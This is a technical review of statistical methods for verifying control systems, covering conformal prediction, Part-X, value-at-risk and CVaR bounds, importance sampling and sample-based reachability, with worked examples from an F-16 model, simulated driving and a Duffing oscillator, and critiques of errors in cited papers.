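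An earlier experiment with this controller shows that inferring a region's safety from its neighbors is risky. In a smaller rectangle, with initial deviations from −0.2 to −0.1, Fan and colleagues found one safe region between −0.2 and −0.15 and another between −0.125 and −0.1. The strip between them, at similar angles, stayed unknown because its interval contained both positive and negative values. An engineer who assumed that performance changes steadily with the starting deviation would have marked the strip safe.

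### How few simulations are enough

Qin and colleagues contrast their method with statistical model checking, where the guarantee depends on the number of runs. They write that their method can provide the required guarantee "with any number of samples", since fewer samples only make the interval wider.

The rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ must not exceed n, because there are only n calibration residuals to choose from. This requires n ≥ (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 calibration runs for ε = 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer runs, the only valid choice is an infinite d. Lindemann and colleagues build this into their definition by adding infinity to the list of residuals before taking the quantile. The claim is then formally true, but an interval from minus infinity to infinity is useless to an engineer, and every region would be unknown.

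This matters for the glucose cases, which use Simglucose, a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, to test whether an adolescent patient's blood glucose stays below a limit over a day with two, three, four or five meals. The journal article lists 10 simulations per region. Half of them are for calibration, which gives five residuals, but the method needs the sixth smallest because ⌈6 × 0.95⌉ = 6. If the program used the largest of the five instead, the symmetry argument would support a coverage of only 5/6, or 83%, rather than 95%. The surrogate is also weak, because a plane over five parameters has six coefficients and there are only five training runs.

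The reported results should have been impossible under the strict rule. The article lists 100% of the volume as safe for three, four and five meals. In the 2020 version, Fan and colleagues give reference values from a much larger set of simulations, which put the unsafe volume for five meals at 6.6%. A region with that failure rate does not meet the 95% level it is labeled with. Ten runs could easily miss the problem, since all ten pass with probability 0.934^10, or about 50%.

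The method did better on the two-meal case. With the stricter of two glucose limits, it marked about 54% of the volume unsafe, compared with a reference value of 52.5%. Even ten simulations are enough to reveal failures when roughly half of all runs fail.

### Average coverage and the coverage of one calibration set

With 50 calibration runs, the rank is available and the proof holds. But the probability in the proof is over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new run. This probability, called marginal coverage, is an average over all the calibration sets that a verifier might have drawn, so coverage with a particular set can be higher or lower. Training-conditional coverage, which Lindemann and colleagues call calibration-conditional, is the probability that the next run falls inside the interval, given the surrogate and calibration set that the verifier actually has.

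If the residuals have a continuous distribution, the distribution of the interval's true coverage is known exactly. Replacing each calibration residual with the probability that a new residual is smaller gives n independent numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true coverage is the kth smallest of these numbers, so it follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, a result that Lindemann and colleagues credit to a 2012 paper by Vladimir Vovk.

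The true coverage is below 95% exactly when at least k of the n uniform numbers are below 0.95. For n = 50 and k = 49 the probability of this is

0.95^50 + 50·0.05·0.95^49 = 7.7% + 20.2% = 27.9%.

An interval computed from 50 calibration runs covers 96.1% of new runs on average, but more than a quarter of such intervals cover less than 95%, and one in twenty covers less than 91%.

| Calibration runs | Residual used as d | Average coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 95% |
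|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest | 95.0% | 38% |
| 50 | second largest | 96.1% | 28% |
| 59 | largest | 98.3% | 4.8% |
| 93 | second largest | 97.9% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th largest | 95.0% | 48% |

With the standard rank, a larger calibration set makes a shortfall smaller but, as the last row shows, not less likely. With 1,000 runs, the true coverage is below 93.8% in one case out of twenty. To make shortfalls rare, the verifier has to choose a higher rank than the formula for marginal coverage gives.

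At 95% confidence, the smallest usable calibration set has 59 runs, and d is their largest residual. With 93 runs, d can be the second largest. These are the same numbers of runs as in the bounds for zero failures and one failure, because the arithmetic is identical, with "the residual exceeds d" in place of "the run fails". Lindemann and colleagues give a simpler but much looser correction, which replaces ε by ε − √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) in the rank formula. With ε and β both at 5%, it takes about 640 calibration runs before d is finite.

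### Labels chosen after seeing the data

Marginal coverage may be enough for a single prediction, but it may not be enough for a safety label, because the method calls a region safe only when d is small enough. Small values of d come disproportionately from calibration sets that happened to miss the bad runs, and those sets have low true coverage.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a robustness of about 1 throughout a region. The prediction is almost exact for 90% of θ, but for the other 10% the true robustness is −1, which gives a residual of 2. If at least two of the 50 calibration runs come from the failing part, d is 2, the interval runs from −1 to 3, and the rule labels the region unknown. If at most one does, which happens for 3.4% of calibration sets, d is tiny and the rule labels the region safe. Averaged over all calibration sets, the interval contains the robustness of a new run 99.7%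 of the time, above the required 95%. But whenever the rule labels this region safe, the label is false, because 10% of the region's runs fail.

Qin and colleagues state in one theorem that if v_min − d is positive, a run from the region satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − ε. The example violates this statement even though it has the marginal coverage that the proof relies on, so the theorem does not follow from marginal coverage. The same objection applies to their statement about all safe regions combined, which they derive from this theorem.

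Training-conditional coverage fixes the argument. If the true coverage is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − β over the calibration set, the probability of a false safe label is at most β, because the label can be false only when coverage falls below 1 − ε. With the largest residual from 59 calibration runs, the region in the example is falsely labeled safe for only 0.2% of calibration sets.

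The 59 calibration runs support the guarantee for only one region. For all the labels on a map of 364 regions to hold together with 95% confidence, the union bound gives each region a β of 0.05/364, which raises the calibration set to 174 runs per region. With 50 training runs per region as before, the mountain-car map would need about 82,000 simulations instead of 36,400. The verifier must also set a maximum number of regions in advance. Qin and colleagues suggest reusing a region's simulations after cutting it. This is harmless for training runs, but calibration runs are no longer fresh once they have influenced the decision to cut.

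For the safe label alone, the surrogate makes the test harder to pass without strengthening the guarantee. If d is the largest of 59 residuals and v_min − d is positive, then all 59 calibration runs have positive robustness, because none lies more than d below its prediction. The same runs therefore pass the ordinary zero-failure test, which needs no surrogate or optimiser. But all 59 runs can have positive robustness even when v_min − d is negative. The surrogate is instead useful for predicting the robustness at each θ and showing where to make the next cut. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate can miss rare unsafe points if its training set contains none of them, and that the region containing those points may then be labelled safe.

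### Part-X

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) builds the same kind of map using falsification, the search for failing runs. An engineer cannot conclude much from a search that finds no failure before its budget runs out, so Part-X also estimates how much of the parameter space fails.

Part-X fits a separate Gaussian process in every undecided region. It spreads the first points evenly over the region, then adds points where the model predicts a lower robustness than any found so far. It then computes a band around the prediction, 1.96 standard deviations wide on each side. Part-X labels a region satisfying if the whole band is above zero and violating if the whole band is below zero. Otherwise it cuts the region in two along a random axis. Unlike the conformal method, which never revises a label, Part-X continues to run some simulations in labeled regions and removes a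 label if the new data contradict it.

Using many local models helps because robustness functions often jump, and a single smooth model fits jumps poorly. For instance, a jump occurs where a small change in θ makes a car miss the top of a hill.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. The width of the band comes from the Gaussian process itself, not from held-out errors. The analysis also assumes that the model passes cross-validation on its first points and that the process's hyperparameters, which set how quickly the function varies, are known. In practice, Part-X estimates the hyperparameters from the same data.

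Second, Part-X finds the extremes of the band by sampling. It takes the lowest value among 100 or more random points, repeats this ten or more times and averages the results. The lowest sampled value is never below the true minimum, so the average is too high. An optimiser that tries points errs in the same unsafe direction. Part-X subtracts an allowance for the variation between repetitions, but this does not remove the bias.

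Thirdly, the bound on the error within a region is loose. It is

(ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2·ln n + 1)/n,

where n is the number of points, α the allowed probability that the bound is false, and P a probability that the model assigns. Even with P = 1 and α = 5%, a region with 20 points gets a bound of 50%, and it would take about 310 points to reach 5%. Such theorems also assume independent draws, whereas Part-X chooses many of its points by search.

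On test functions with a known shape, the estimates were nevertheless good. For the Goldstein-Price function on a square of area 4, random sampling put the area below zero at 0.302, and the Gaussian processes gave 0.304. The more cautious count, which adds up the violating and undecided boxes, gave between 0.97 and 1.23. For Himmelblau's function on a square of area 100, the Gaussian processes gave about 17.7 and random sampling 17.0. With the 150,000 random samples that Pedrielli and colleagues state, sampling error explains only about 0.1 of this 0.7 difference. The Gaussian-process estimate was therefore probably slightly off, although it hardly varied between repetitions and was identical for the 50%, 95% and 99% quantiles of the model.

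The conformal method takes the sampling distribution as given, which lets its proof avoid assumptions about the robustness function. Pedrielli and colleagues criticise this choice because selecting better points could improve the method's performance. The two approaches can be combined, since only the calibration runs have to come from D. A verifier could choose the training half with a search like that of Part-X, get a better surrogate near the border, and keep the conformal guarantee.

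### Intervals whose width varies

The conformal interval in these studies has the same half-width d at every θ. When the surrogate is accurate over most of a region but poor near a jump, the errors near the jump set the width everywhere, so the interval is wider than necessary where the surrogate is accurate. Qin and colleagues leave to future work two existing techniques that would make d a function of θ and shorten the intervals.

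Locally weighted conformal prediction uses a second model, σ̂(θ), to estimate the size of the surrogate's error at θ. Step 4 now divides each residual by σ̂(θ). If d is the chosen quantile of these scaled residuals, the interval at θ is μ̂(θ) ± d·σ̂(θ). The proof is unchanged because the scaled residuals are exchangeable for the same reason as before. The standard deviation of a Gaussian process is a natural candidate for σ̂. Calibration would correct this standard deviation if it were too small on average, a protection Part-X lacks.

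The other technique uses quantile regression to fit a lower and an upper curve meant to enclose most of the robustness values. It then uses the calibration set to move both curves outwards or inwards by the same amount. In a deterministic simulator, each θ has exactly one robustness value, so the distance between the curves reflects how badly the fitted functions match the true one rather than noise in the values.

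If the width of the prediction interval varies with θ, the verifier has to bound the minimum of μ̂(θ) − d·σ̂(θ) over a region to label it, instead of the minimum of μ̂ alone. This is a harder optimisation problem, but the verifier may be able to label the region safe without splitting it again.

Coverage is an average over the region, so a narrow interval at some θ is not a separate guarantee for that θ. Qin and colleagues note that coverage at every θ is a much stronger property and hard to achieve without assumptions about the distribution. If the interval misses at most 5% of runs in the whole region, all the misses could fall in the half where the surrogate seemed accurate, and the miss rate there could be 10%. A verifier who wants the 5% level for that half has to calibrate on runs drawn from it alone.

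## Severe and rare failures in an F-16 model and in simulated driving

A map of safe and unsafe regions shows where a controller fails, but not by how much. Suppose two controllers for the braking car both stop 1 m short of the obstacle in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, the first rolls 0.25 m too far and the second 20 m. Their failure probabilities are identical, so engineers tell them apart using risk measures, which come from finance.

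### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Both measures treat negative robustness, −ρ, as a cost. The value-at-risk at tail fraction ε is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε:

VaR = inf { ζ : P(−ρ ≤ ζ) ≥ 1 − ε }.

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of runs. With ε = 5%, both controllers have a value-at-risk of −1 m, because 95% of their runs do at least that well. The worst 5% of runs are the 1% that fail and another 4% that stop 1 m short. Their average cost is −0.75 m for the first controller and 3.2 m for the second, so only CVaR distinguishes the two controllers.

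Some runs can fail even when the risk is negative. For the braking car with speeds uniform between 15 and 22 m/s, the value-at-risk at 5% is −0.70 m and the CVaR is −0.23 m, although 1.3% of runs end in a crash. At ε = 1% both are positive, at 0.06 m and 0.15 m. The value-at-risk is zero or below exactly when the failure probability is at most ε, so its sign adds no information to a failure probability, but its size does. The value-at-risk and CVaR also depend on what ρ measures, so an engineer who cares about impact speed has to include it in the score.

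### What the worst of N runs guarantees

*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) applies the zero-failure bound to value-at-risk, with the highest sampled cost as the threshold instead of zero. All N sampled costs fall below the true value-at-risk with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new run has at most probability ε of exceeding the highest sampled cost.

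Akella and colleagues tested the bound on three simulated wheeled robots with conventional controllers. Each robot had to reach a goal within 30 seconds and stay at least 0.15 m from the others. With ε = 2.75% and a confidence error of one in a million, the formula requires 496 runs. They used 500, and the worst robustness was 0.0103. Of 20,000 fresh runs, 0.13% had lower robustness. They repeated the procedure 50 times, and the share of runs below the bound never exceeded 1.14%. With six robots instead of three, 500 runs were again enough.

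The worst score varied widely. In one repetition it was −2.26, which means that sample contained a failure, unlike the first. If 0.13% of runs fail, about half of all samples of 500 contain no failure. The worst score is therefore a valid bound but a poor estimate of how bad failures are.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) used the bound to train a robot that evades a moving obstacle. The researchers first verified a conventional controller with random disturbances added to its commands. They then trained a neural network to choose those disturbances for better performance, and verified the combined system. This second check is necessary because the first covers most random disturbances but not all, and a trained network can consistently choose the rare bad ones.

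CVaR is harder to bound than value-at-risk because a one-in-a-billion disaster will almost never appear in the sample but can raise the average cost of the tail without limit. A guarantee therefore needs a known upper bound on the cost of a run. Even so, the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) finds that verification work uses CVaR and similar measures more often than value-at-risk.

### The F-16 model

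Qin and colleagues compared risk measures with conformal intervals on a simulated F-16 fighter. The model has 13 state variables and includes tables of wind-tunnel data. An autopilot sets targets for acceleration, roll rate and throttle, and an inner controller moves the control surfaces to reach them. The inner controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, a conventional feedback law computed from a linearised model. Because no part of this system is learned, the case shows how the method performs on a large nonlinear simulator but doesn't test it on a neural network.

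Each scenario has two parameters and a requirement that must hold for ten seconds. The conformal partitioning algorithm produced these volumes:

| Scenario | Initial conditions | Requirement | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-up | Angle of attack −10° to 0°, pitch −30° to 0° | Pitch rate at most 120° per second | 43.5% | 56.1% | 0.4% |
| Level flight | Altitude 500 to 65,000 ft, speed 130 to 1,200 ft/s | Angle of attack at most 35° | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0.0% |
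| Ground collision avoidance | Angle of attack 0.075 to 0.1 rad, roll −0.1 to −0.075 rad | Altitude never below zero | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

The first two unsafe volumes have simple causes. In the pull-up scenario, Qin and colleagues changed the controller's gains to provoke violations. In level flight, a single regulator has to cover a much wider range of altitudes and speeds than its linearised model describes, and the aircraft stalls in part of that range.

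In the third scenario, the aircraft dives and the autopilot has to level the wings and pull up. The map for this scenario matched a dense grid of simulations poorly. Qin and colleagues explain that robustness rises and falls repeatedly across the rectangle, so the surrogate fits the negative points, which are the majority, and the method marks the whole region unsafe. They suggest running more simulations per region or using a more flexible surrogate.

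This explanation is incomplete, because a poor fit should produce large residuals, a wide interval and the label "unknown", and none of the volume has that label. The 2020 rule that one failed run makes a region unsafe would explain the result if the program still applied it. Even if only 5% of runs in a region fail, there is a 99.4% chance of at least one failure in 100 runs. Where good and bad starting conditions are closely mixed, nearly every region would be labeled unsafe, and the 96% would be a poor measure of how often the aircraft hits the ground.

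### How often the two kinds of label disagreed

For each region, Qin and colleagues also computed both risk measures at the 95% level, once with −ρ as the cost and once with ρ, to get a lower and an upper limit on robustness. They then counted the regions that the conformal method had labelled safe or unsafe but for which the risk measure led to another conclusion:

| Runs per region | VaR of −ρ | CVaR of −ρ | VaR of ρ | CVaR of ρ |
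|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.7% | 71.4% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 4.9% | 46.4% | 29.0% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 10.1% | 27.7% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The article reports a maximum disagreement below 5%, but this is true only for 100 or more runs. The first two rows, with five and ten runs, are not a fair test because half of those runs is too few for a finite conformal interval at this level.

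Agreement between the methods does not show that either is right. Qin and colleagues estimated value-at-risk as the plain percentile of the sampled scores, which has no finite-sample guarantee. With 100 runs, the 95th smallest cost is below the true 95% value-at-risk in about 62% of samples, compared with 0.6% for the largest cost. A verifier who wants a guarantee should use the largest cost, as Akella and colleagues do.

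The article's formula for CVaR also contains an error. Qin and colleagues write ε for the confidence level, here 0.95, where Akella and colleagues write it for the tail. With that meaning, the standard formula is

CVaR = 1/(1 − ε) · ∫ VaR_γ dγ, with γ running from ε to 1.

The printed integral runs from 0 to ε with no factor in front, so it covers the better 95% of runs. For the braking car it gives −8.3 m instead of −0.23 m, which would make the worst runs look much safer than they are. If ε is instead the tail fraction, as in Akella and colleagues' notation, the limits are correct and only the factor 1/ε is missing. That omission would change the size of the result but not its sign, so it would not affect the labels, which depend only on the sign. The program probably averaged the correct tail, because the CVaR of −ρ falls outside the conformal interval more often than the value-at-risk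 does (35% against 28% of regions at 100 runs), as expected of a more conservative measure.

### Comparing neural controllers by their tails

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) correct for sample size by raising the percentile by √(ln(π²N²/(3β))/(2N)), where N is the number of runs and β is the confidence error. For 50,000 runs at 95% confidence, the correction is 1.6 percentage points, so they use the 91.6th percentile to bound the 90th. The correction is large in small samples. At ε = 5%, any finite bound requires about 4,200 runs, compared with 59 for the worst-of-N method.

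Cleaveland and colleagues trained six neural networks to steer a small racing car round a corner using lidar distances, and simulated each 50,000 times under several sensor models. With the sensor model from training, all six had negative risk at ε = 10%. When five of the 21 lidar rays dropped out, all six had positive risk. Controller 4 then had the lowest value-at-risk, 0.026, but only the third-lowest CVaR, 0.106. It ranked fourth on both measures under a third sensor model, a neural network trained on real lidar data. Cleaveland and colleagues see this as a reason to look at the extreme tail before choosing a controller. This is one reversal among six controllers, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

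Their second case is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Four networks ranked similarly in a simple model and in a detailed physics engine. But with only 300 runs per network in the physics engine, the correction is 16 percentage points. Adding that to the 90th percentile gives more than 100%, so the value-at-risk figures from the physics engine can only be estimates, not bounds.

The bound for CVaR mistakenly uses the confidence level in place of the tail fraction. As printed, it would bound the average of the worst 90% of runs. For the car, the reported CVaR values all exceed the corresponding values-at-risk, so the computation seems to have used the correct tail fraction.

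### Searching for failures

Risk measures describe the worst few percent of runs. If failures are much rarer than that, the sample may not contain any. Estimating a small probability p with a relative standard error r takes about 1/(p·r²) runs with plain sampling, or ten million for p = 10⁻⁵ and r = 10%. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a robot policy that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs, so seeing 100 failures would take about 280,000 simulations.

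Falsification avoids this burden by searching for one failing run. An optimiser runs a simulation at some θ, measures the robustness and moves to a θ where the predicted robustness is lower. For the braking car, it would soon reach 22 m/s and find a crash. Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure.

If the search finds no failure, the verifier cannot report a probability, because the search did not draw its runs from D. Suppose better brakes keep the robustness positive at every speed except between 16.0 and 16.1 m/s, where a sensor fault causes crashes. A search that follows the falling robustness goes to 22 m/s and stays there, however many runs it makes. But 1.4% of uniformly drawn speeds lead to a crash, so 299 random runs would have an almost 99% probability of including at least one.

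A high failure rate during a search also doesn't measure how likely failures are. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck when another vehicle cuts in ahead and noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs, so the collision probability is at most 0.15% with 95% confidence.

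They then used adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learning agent chooses the noise at every time step. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the noise's probability. If a run ends without a collision, the agent receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. The agent therefore learns to cause collisions with the most probable noise it can. After 1,000 training runs, 94.6% of its test runs ended in a collision. This percentage measures how well the agent causes collisions, so it does not contradict the 0.15%.

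The agent tended to repeat one pattern of failure. A second method trained a diffusion model, a type of model best known for generating images, on the least safe 30% of runs in each round. It caused a collision in only about 3% of runs, but the noise that caused these collisions was more varied and far more probable. Warner and colleagues judged four of its nine collisions unavoidable at the truck's maximum braking and blamed the planner for the other five. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes similar staged training. Sitorus and colleagues let an agent steer several ships towards a vessel with a black-box collision-avoidance system, and they state that such a search does not prove the system correct.

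### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also concentrates its runs on dangerous θ, but it corrects for having done so. The verifier draws θ from a proposal distribution with density q instead of from D with density f, and gives each run the weight w(θ) = f(θ)/q(θ). The estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(θᵢ) · 1{run i fails}.

Its expected value is ∫ (f/q)·1{fail}·q dθ = ∫ f·1{fail} dθ = p, so the estimate is right on average. This requires only that q is positive at every failing θ that D can produce.

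For the braking car, D is uniform from 15 to 22 m/s, and speeds above 21.91 m/s fail. If the proposal is uniform from 21 to 22 m/s, its density there is 1 and D's is 1/7, so every run has weight 1/7. About 91 of 1,000 runs crash, which gives an estimate of 0.091/7 = 1.3%. The standard error is 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for 1,000 runs from D. Sampling from D would need more than seven times as many runs for the same accuracy.

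In practice nobody knows where the failures are. The ideal proposal is D restricted to the failing θ. All its weights equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer, but constructing it requires knowing p. The cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds:

1. Draw θ from the current proposal and simulate.
2. Keep the runs with the lowest robustness, for example the worst tenth.
3. Refit the proposal to these runs, using their weights.
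4. Repeat until the worst runs are failures, then draw a fresh sample for the estimate.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a version that fits a mixture of distributions, which can cover several separate failure regions.

### The 2018 driving study

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system. The car under test shared two kilometres of simulated Californian motorway with five cars driven by neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The parameter vector had roughly 500 entries, including starting positions, speeds and 404 network weights that determined how the other cars drove. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

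The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. In scenarios drawn from its proposal distribution, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that the method, unlike falsification, ranks dangerous scenarios by how likely they are in normal traffic, so engineers know which to fix first.

The speed-up does not count the simulations used to learn the proposal. For the controller that used only lidar, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, and the estimate took another 100,000. At the strictest threshold, the estimate had a standard error of 8.9 per million. Plain sampling with all 600,000 simulations would have had a lower standard error, about 4.5 per million. The search would be worthwhile if engineers could reuse the proposal for later versions of the car. For a second controller, which used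 camera images, the search took only 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations.

### Estimates that are confidently too low

The estimates themselves raise a further doubt. These are the probabilities per million runs, with standard errors:

| Controller | Threshold | Cross-entropy method | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 0.14 s | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Lidar only | 0.15 s | 66 ± 15 | 81 ± 8 |
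| Lidar only | 0.19 s | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| Lidar only | 0.20 s | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| With camera | 0.22 s | 59 ± 18 | 113 ± 46 |
| With camera | 0.23 s | 130 ± 29 | 206 ± 62 |
| With camera | 0.24 s | 190 ± 31 | 432 ± 90 |
| With camera | 0.25 s | 452 ± 135 | 675 ± 113 |

Seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are lower than those from plain sampling, two of them by about 2.5 combined standard errors. Rows for the same controller share runs, so this is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. Still, we would expect this pattern if the proposal distribution undersamples some kinds of dangerous scenarios.

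For example, suppose the braking car also has a fault that causes crashes between 15 and 15.07 m/s, which adds 1 percentage point to the failure probability and brings it to 2.3%. A proposal limited to speeds from 21 to 22 m/s never samples these speeds, so the estimate is still 1.3% with a small standard error. More runs shrink the standard error but don't correct the estimate.

If the proposal now draws 1% of its runs from D, the estimate is right on average, but each run has only a one in 10,000 chance of landing in the new region. In 90% of samples of 1,000 runs, no run lands there, and the estimate is again about 1.3%. In most of the other samples, one run does, and its weight of 100 adds ten percentage points to the estimate. The standard error is computed from the same sample, so it doesn't reflect this risk until such a run appears. The camera results may show a mild form of this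 problem. Between thresholds of 0.24 and 0.25 s, both the estimate and its standard error jump, as they would if a few heavily weighted runs had just crossed the limit.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give a bound that accounts for unseen heavy weights. They draw a fraction α of runs from a suspected failure region and the rest from D, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With V as the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, their proof shows that, with confidence 1 − β,

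p ≤ p̂ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

The printed theorem mistakenly puts the last term under the square root. In a test where a car must brake behind another, the gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the usual binomial bound.

Choosing the suspected region well does not shrink the last term. With α = ½ and 95% confidence, bringing that term below 0.1% takes about 17,200 runs, even if none fail, while the zero-failure test needs 2,995 to certify a failure probability of at most 0.1%. The method therefore helps most when failures occur and the verifier wants to know their probability precisely.

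Large weights are more likely when there are many parameters, because each weight is the product of one ratio per independent parameter. If each of 404 ratios is 1.05, their product is about 360 million. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept their proposal close to D, but this also limited how far it could move towards the failures.

Subset simulation avoids such weights by splitting a rare event into steps. It estimates how often the robustness falls below a first level, then how often runs below that level also fall below a lower one, and so on down to zero. Six steps with a probability of 10% each give a total probability of one in a million. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests, recommends the technique for rare but realistic traffic situations. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar methods and that the number of scenario parameters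 is a key limitation.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of rare events that arise from an AI agent's own random choices. Hongseok Namkoong, a coauthor, also worked on the 2018 driving study. The method builds the proposal by slightly changing the weights of the agent's own model, with a training objective that balances making the events more frequent against keeping the estimates stable. Yang and colleagues tested it on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. They had an independent estimate of every event's probability, which is necessary for detecting when a method's answers are too low.

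## One reachable set estimated from samples in three ways

The bounds so far concern the robustness of each run, which is a single number. Someone verifying the system may also want to know where it can be at a given time, for instance to check later whether another vehicle's path crosses that region. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at t, over all allowed θ. One can sample points from this set by drawing θ from D, running the simulator until t, and recording the final state, called the endpoint.

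The reachable set is estimated by a region R̂ = {x : g(x) ≤ 0} drawn around the endpoints of sampled runs, where g is negative inside the region, zero on its boundary and positive outside. The violation probability V(R̂) is the probability that the endpoint of a new run falls outside R̂. A PAC guarantee bounds V(R̂) by ε with confidence 1 − β, so it covers most values of θ.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared three ways of certifying such a region. Their test system is the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear oscillator driven by a periodic force, which contains no learned component. In the version used by Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, it follows

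ẍ = −0.05·ẋ + x − x³ + 0.4·cos(1.3t).

θ holds the initial position, between 0.95 and 1.05, and the initial velocity, between −0.05 and 0.05. The endpoint is the position and velocity at t = 100. With these constants the motion is chaotic. The 2026 comparison starts from an ellipse fitted to 1,500 endpoints and sets β to one in a billion.

### The three procedures

Scenario optimisation uses the same data to fit the region and certify it. It finds the smallest ellipse that contains all N sampled endpoints. An ellipse in the plane is described by five numbers, two for its centre and three for its size, shape and direction. At most five of the points determine the smallest ellipse, and removing any other point leaves it unchanged.

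The average violation probability is at most 5/(N + 1), or 0.33% for N = 1,500. A new endpoint lies outside the smallest ellipse around the N old ones only if it is one of the at most five points that determine the smallest ellipse around all N + 1. By symmetry, each of the N + 1 endpoints is equally likely to be one of those points.

The PAC version also allows the verifier to discard k samples, so that a few outliers do not inflate the region. If the region has n free numbers and the constraints are convex in them, the guarantee holds when

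C(k + n − 1, k) · Σ C(N,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, where i runs from 0 to k + n − 1.

For the ellipse with N = 1,500, β = 10⁻⁹ and no discarded samples, this gives ε = 2.1%. Xue and colleagues use the simpler condition ε ≥ (2/N)·(ln(1/β) + n), which gives 3.4%.

Split conformal prediction resizes an existing ellipse. The verifier draws K fresh endpoints, computes g for each, and sorts these scores. The new boundary passes through the endpoint whose score has rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. The proof is the same as for the mountain car, with g in place of the residual.

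The holdout method leaves the ellipse as it is. The verifier draws M fresh endpoints and counts the number k that fall outside. The bound ε is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for k failures in M runs, which solves

Σ C(M,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(M−i) = β, with i running from 0 to k.

| Method | Fixed before seeing the data | Computed from the data | Effect on the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario optimisation with discarding | N, ε, β, and from these k | the region | fits it |
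| Split conformal prediction | the original region, K, ε, β | the new boundary | resizes it |
| Holdout | the region, M, β | k and ε | none |

### Five violations in 1,500 runs

Suppose five of 1,500 fresh endpoints fall outside the ellipse, as expected from an average violation probability of 0.33%. Solving the holdout equation for k = 5 and β = 10⁻⁹ gives ε = 2.2%. This bound is nearly seven times the observed rate because the confidence is so high, and at β = 5% it would be 0.7%.

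Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to a rank chosen in advance, so a verifier cannot simply set the rank from the five observed violations. In the 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues fix this with a union bound. The count could be any whole number from 0 to K, so they give each of the K + 1 possibilities a confidence error of β/(K + 1). For K = 1,500, that error is 6.7 × 10⁻¹³, and ε rises from 2.2% to 2.8%.

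They prove that the conformal bound obtained in this way is always larger than the holdout bound. With 1,500 fresh runs, the conformal bound averaged 2.80% over 50 trials and the holdout bound averaged 2.26%. With 15,000 runs, the averages were 0.84% and 0.73%. The difference comes from choosing the rank after looking at the data, so a verifier can avoid it by fixing the rank beforehand.

### An error that left the numbers intact

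The union bound corrects a mistake in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023). They studied three cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. A neural network estimates the states from which a collision is unavoidable, and the remaining states form a claimed safe set. Lin and Bansal simulated random starting states from this set, counted the k that led to a collision, and used k in both the conformal and the scenario formulas as if they had chosen it in advance.

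Their conformal theorem states that the safe fraction of the set follows a Beta distribution whose parameters depend on k. But the set was fixed before the simulations, so its safe fraction is constant and k is random. The Beta distribution applies to a set whose boundary depends on the calibration data. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, had already objected that the scenario bound with discarding also requires the number of discards to be fixed in advance.

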